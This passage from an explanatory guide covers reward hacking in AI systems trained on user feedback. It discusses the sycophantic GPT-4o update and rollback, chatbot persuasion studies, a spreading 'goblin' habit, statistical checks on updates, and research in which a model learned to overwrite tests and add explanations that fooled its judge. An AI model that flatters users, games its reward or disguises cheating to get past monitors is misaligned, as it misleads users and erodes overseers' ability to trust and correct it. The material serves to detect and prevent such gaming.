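In one design that could carry over, the developer first builds a model of what the user likes, then rewards the engagement that this model predicts instead of the engagement that occurs. For the strong-left reader, the model would keep predicting a 40% chance of a click on left-wing articles however polarised the reader became. Showing a right-wing article would still lose 0.3 of a click but would no longer gain anything later.

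The drawback is that people's interests also change without the system's influence. If a reader becomes interested in politics on their own, the system will keep showing them too little of it until somebody updates the model. Each update will also include some changes that the system caused, unless the developer can separate them from the changes that it didn't. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider that separation an unsolved problem. They also mention Farquhar and others (2022), who use causal inference to limit a system's ability to find opportunities for manipulation.

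Having a person write the text closes the second path for the guide, but it doesn't work for a chatbot, because people use a chatbot for the text it writes.

### How strongly chatbots influence people

The case for accepting these drawbacks depends partly on how much a chatbot can change what people think. Chatbots can change people's minds quite a lot in direct conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than world championship debaters did, and were almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

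Those participants had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some users of the normal version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

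| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income, and its arguments had little effect when it did. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the participants had not encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Among people who did have a persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open persuasive conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4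 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the researchers found no sign that their views moved further, possibly because the chatbot mentioned the subject only in passing. It spent a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

This is good evidence that a company would struggle to secretly change political views by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction and was not trained on its users' reactions. Training on those reactions would reinforce whichever kind of influence raised the reward, which would be a rating or a return visit rather than an opinion about basic income.

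Users' reactions might even have discouraged this kind of persuasion. People given the covert version were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. When Velez and colleagues compared covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert ones higher. A system trained on such scores would probably argue with its users less and agree with them more.

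An AI agent has many more openings to influence people when they hand over a whole task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Following the agent probably did little harm, since both options were reasonable. But if training had taught the agent to favour whichever method produced the most pleasing result, the specialists' explanations would seldom have revealed it.

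## Testing updates and catching gaming

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users had done well on most of the company's tests. OpenAI's later, detailed account of the launch shows how a team can measure an update carefully and still miss that it has gamed the reward.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included improvements to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Training already used other signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe.

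OpenAI first ran offline tests, which score a model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results also favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

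Staff who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave also tested it by hand, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them to please them. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against good metrics, and decided to launch.

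The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

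OpenAI established that the model had become more sycophantic, that the update included the new reward, and that its tests had missed the problem. It was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes in the update may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

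Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is plausible, but none of these accounts describes training the same update again without the thumbs ratings to see whether the flattery disappears, which would settle the question. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the update an example of reward hacking. That seems fair even if the ratings were only part of the cause, since flattery won approval without helping anyone.

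The A/B test couldn't have shown whether the updated model was gaming its reward. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used in both training and the test, so either a better model or a more flattering one would have scored well. User preferences and daily use are separate measures, but flattery can raise those too.

Suppose a team thinks an update has an 80% chance of being a real improvement and a 20% chance of having gamed the reward. If either kind of update would win the A/B test 90% of the time, a win leaves those chances unchanged. Now suppose that on another measure, a real improvement would win 80% of the time and an update that gamed the reward would win only 20% of the time. A win on that measure raises the chance of a real improvement to 94%, and a loss lowers it to 50%.

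### OpenAI's changes after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, consider an opt-in trial phase, and weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily in training.

There is good evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on an offline test where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the offline result may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy that kind of scoring. The real-traffic figures are more convincing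 because they come from a random sample of answers, though they still depend on whoever or whatever judged those answers.

The company has also applied the test to a smaller update. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It also now announces some minor changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 describe an update that made GPT-5.5 Instant's responses easier to read, with fewer bullet points.

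A new test can reveal faults in a model that is already in use. In October 2025 OpenAI created two difficult sets of conversations, one about emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one about delusions and mania. It ran them on the new version and on the August version, which had launched without either test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version's answers were acceptable in 51% of the first set and 27% of the second, compared with 98% and 93% for the October version. OpenAI had built the sets around cases its models handled badly, so ordinary conversations would have gone much better.

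It is less clear whether OpenAI gives long-term satisfaction more weight, or whether it has ever stopped a launch because testers had doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an internal memo from October 2025 that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. People may return daily because a product is useful, but daily return was also one of the measures on which the flattering version had scored higher.

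### Five checks for an update

Before training starts, a team should choose an outcome measure that it will never use as a reward. For the guide, this could be a count of visitors who show a code from the app at the museum door. If recorded arrivals rise but the door count doesn't, the guide may be sending people to the locked side gate. The door count would miss other harms, such as a frightening walk down an unlit staircase.

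The team also has to avoid repeatedly picking versions by this measure. If it trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best door count, part of the winner's lead will be luck. With 8,000 trips per version and a true arrival rate of 95% for all of them, the best of the twenty will typically look about 0.45 percentage points better than it is. Measuring the winner again on a fresh sample of trips corrects this.

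Next, the team should follow up on a random sample of all episodes, including those with no feedback, after users have had time to learn the outcome. The audit of silent trips did this for part of the guide's log. A follow-up would expose invented booking confirmations, but would miss people who don't reply and harm that people never discover.

Small groups are also easy to miss. If a chatbot misleads 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. A sample of 150 reduces that chance to about 5%, but one or two bad answers would hardly look like a pattern. A team that suspects a particular group is at risk should sample more people from it.

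Keeping a random 5% of users on an older version for several months reveals losses that build up slowly. The comparison is fair because a holiday or a new phone system affects both groups. Those users have to wait for improvements, and the comparison misses any fault that the older version shares. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too sycophantic, so comparing the update with it would have understated the update's flattery.

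Reading the transcripts with the highest rewards can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as a cheerful goodbye in reply to a greeting. The team should mix in some randomly chosen transcripts and hide the scores, so that readers can tell how the high-reward transcripts differ from the rest. Readers also need the system's own records, or they will miss cases like the false booking confirmations.

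AI models can help with the reading. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search in which OpenAI's models found conversations where the user's mood got worse and looked for what the assistant had done wrong. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant, without checking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted whole rows. This search would tend to miss flattery, which improves the user's mood, so it works best alongside reading the high-reward transcripts.

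OpenAI also tests new models for bad behaviour before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI used this method to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. The method would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

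It can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also stops after one reply, so it provides no evidence of how users would react or whether the advice would work.

Finally, the team should compare versions that differ only in how strongly they optimise the reward, as Meta did with its three weights for hearts. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, provide a stark example from mathematics. They trained a small model on problems where a disguised ID number contained the answer. To measure real ability, they counted only answers that stayed right when the ID number was wrong:

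| | Correct when the ID contained the answer | Correct even with a wrong ID |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 training steps | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| After full training | 67.9% | 5.7% |

Anyone who looked only at the first column would have kept training. The comparison works only if the second column is trustworthy, and it won't reveal gaming that is already at full strength in the least trained version.

### How many trips a test needs

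These comparisons work only with enough data. Suppose an update lowers the guide's arrival rate from p₁ = 95% to p₂ = 94%. The number of trips needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With the guide's figures:

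n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,100

Both versions together need about 16,200 trips. The number grows quickly as the fall gets smaller, because halving the difference takes roughly four times as many trips:

| Fall in arrival rate | Trips per version | Time needed at 1,000 trips a week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 6 days |
| 95% to 94% | 8,100 | 16 weeks |
| 95% to 94.5% | 31,000 | 14 months |
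| 95% to 94.9% | 750,000 | 29 years |

The formula treats every trip as independent. If each visitor takes six trips and the outcomes of the same visitor's trips have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 50% more trips. The team should also assign each visitor to one version, since someone who switches between the two can't judge either one on its own.

An inconclusive result doesn't show that an update is harmless. A team with 1,000 trips could easily miss a fall of one percentage point in the share of people who reach the museum.

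### Updating several times a day

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. A route service with 100,000 trips a day would collect about 21,000 trips in that time, enough to detect a fall of one percentage point but not half a point.

Losses below that limit can add up. Suppose each update lowers the arrival rate by 0.02 points and the company releases four a day. After 30 days the rate has fallen from 95% to 92.6%. Detecting the loss from the first update alone would take about 19 million trips per version. Detecting the whole month's loss would take only about 1,600, so comparing the current version with the one from a month ago is much more useful here than running a larger test of each update.

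In one simulation in a 2019 paper, each new version of a diagnostic program got worse on one measure and improved by half as much on another. If the two measures alternate, with one losing a point while the other gains half a point, both are half a point lower after two updates. When the approval rule compared each version only with the latest approved one, the program ended up significantly worse at recognising both sick and healthy people. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* calls this kind of decline "bio-creep". Rules that compared each new version with every previously approved version kept it under control.

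Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a harmless update has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse, so a team that tests four updates a day can expect a false alarm about every ten days. Rolling back automatically after every alarm will throw away some good updates, but a team that gets used to ignoring alarms may miss a real one.

A reasonable compromise is to check every release for large losses and, each week, compare the current version with an older one using a stricter threshold. Monitoring trends within the product also helps. Cursor noticed Composer's falling edit rate this way, and a single comparison between consecutive versions might not have shown it.

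### Warning signs

Some changes in the log should prompt an investigation even when the reward is rising:

| Sign | Gaming it may indicate | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but follow-up outcomes don't | The policy earns approval in some other way, such as by flattery | The follow-up sample is too small to show the improvement |
| Exclusions grow | Failures are dropping out of the training data | A phone update has broken the logging |
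| Attempts fall | The policy avoids tasks it might fail by refusing or asking questions | Users are making vaguer requests |
| Endings come earlier | The policy gains by stopping, or by choosing tasks that users soon abandon | The system has become faster |
| Endings come later | Each extra step or minute earns reward | Users are bringing longer tasks |
| One phrase spreads | The reward favours wording that happened to accompany good scores | A news story or new feature has made the phrase common |

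Breaking a figure down by user group, setting or type of request often separates the two explanations. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this when its models began mentioning goblins more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for the word to be included in the check that followed, which found that its use had risen by 175%.

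The number of goblin mentions still didn't seem alarming. After the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that 66.7% of all mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although these made up only 2.5% of responses. They mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did, so a general fashion for the word couldn't explain the pattern.

The team then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, and some of the model's own outputs became training examples for later models. This reward came from OpenAI's training design, not from users' ratings, but a phrase that tends to get hearts or thumbs-up from users could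 spread the same way.

### Responding to gaming

Rolling back is the quickest response, and OpenAI's experience shows that it works on a live product. The hard part is choosing which version to restore. OpenAI went back to its March update, even though that version was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A team that has kept held-back results for several old versions can make a better-informed choice. A rollback also doesn't fix the cause, so the next model trained on the same reward may learn to game it in the same way.

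If the data are at fault, the team has to repair the log. For Composer, this meant putting the broken tool calls back in as failures. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, but it also had to remove examples with creature words from its training sets. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress those words. If the guide has been overstating walking times, the team should mark the ratings from those trips so that it can exclude them when training the guide's replacement.

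When the log is accurate but the score is wrong, the team can reprice the behaviour, as Cursor did when Composer asked too many questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this. They keep the original reward and learn a correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

People compare attempts by the policy that games the reward with attempts by a reference policy, such as an older version. When the original reward agrees with people's choice, the method keeps the correction, g, close to zero. When it disagrees, the method mainly lowers the reward for the attempt people judged worse. In the guide example, someone would compare a walk to the locked gate with a walk to the main door, and the correction would lower the score for reaching the gate without changing the score for other arrivals.

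The reward-repair method was tested on four simulated tasks. In one, the reward was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars could not merge. Policies trained on the repaired rewards performed at least as well as those from every competing method, usually after fewer comparisons.

The main reason for caution is that a computer with access to the true objective made all the comparisons. Users who enjoy flattery would prefer the flattering answer, and the correction would then fail to fix the fault or make it worse. To work on live feedback, the method would need judges who know how things turned out.

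A team can also cap the reward or give it less weight, as Meta did with hearts. The guide's team could count any average rating above 4.2 stars as 4.2, so raising the average to 4.4 with a false walking time would earn no extra reward.

Many developers also penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original version. They usually measure this drift with the KL divergence, which adds up the changes in the probabilities of the model's tokens. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a sycophantic tone can slip through because it changes so little of the text. If a model goes from opening 1% of its answers with praise to opening 90% that way, the shift, treated as a single choice, adds about 3.8 to the total for each answer. A harmless change of style that adds 0.02 per token adds 10 over 500 tokens, so a limit loose enough to allow the new style would also allow the praise.

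Stopping training earlier is a crude remedy, but it can recover much of the lost accuracy. In the mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues, going back to step 10 raised real accuracy from 5.7% to 30.5%. They then had that early version answer the training problems, filtered out suspected cheating and trained it on the rest. This raised accuracy to 37.1%, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on clean problems. Early stopping accounted for almost four-fifths of the improvement in mathematics and about half in a similar coding test.

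The filter uses a gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's weights to make a given answer more likely. Honest and cheating answers tend to produce different gradients, so the filter sorts the answers into two groups by gradient. A person then reads 16 examples from each group to identify the cheating one. The filter detected cheating better than two other methods, but became less accurate once more than 90% of answers were cheating.

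### Detectors as part of the reward

Another option is to use a detector throughout training and penalise whatever it flags. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in this way for GPT-5, and measured the result on live traffic. Most published research uses benchmarks instead. None of the reward repair, the gradient method or the experiments below has been tested on live user feedback.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks it could game. In a medical task, each patient's question suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. It became sycophantic even though correct answers earned more.

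Researchers tried two kinds of detector: a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is another language model that reads the answer. Simply penalising flagged answers often failed. In most runs of a coding task where the model could cheat by overwriting the tests, it still learned to do so, and it learned to make the cheating look respectable. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29% when a judge was used, and such explanations made the judge more likely to miss the cheating.

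The detectors worked much better after Wong and colleagues made them more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. They also dropped answers the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In the medical task, both detectors then reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a third task, writing biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to earn points for detail, but the improved probe helped only slightly.

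Dropping answers worked here because the cheating would otherwise have earned a reward. Cursor's mistake with Composer was dropping answers that should have been penalised.

A detector may stop raising alarms because the cheating has stopped, or because training has made the detector useless. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by rerunning the detector on 278 answers already known to be cheating. When the detector's verdict was part of the reward, cheating stayed low in all three training runs and the detector still flagged nearly all of the known cases. When training adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the detector's score, the detector flagged none of them.

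Switching to a different judge for the final test doesn't fully solve this. In the first three coding runs that Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A model that learns to satisfy one sycophancy judge may therefore also look better to another. Asking users later what happened, or counting how many people visited the museum, gives results that don't depend on how convincing the answer was.
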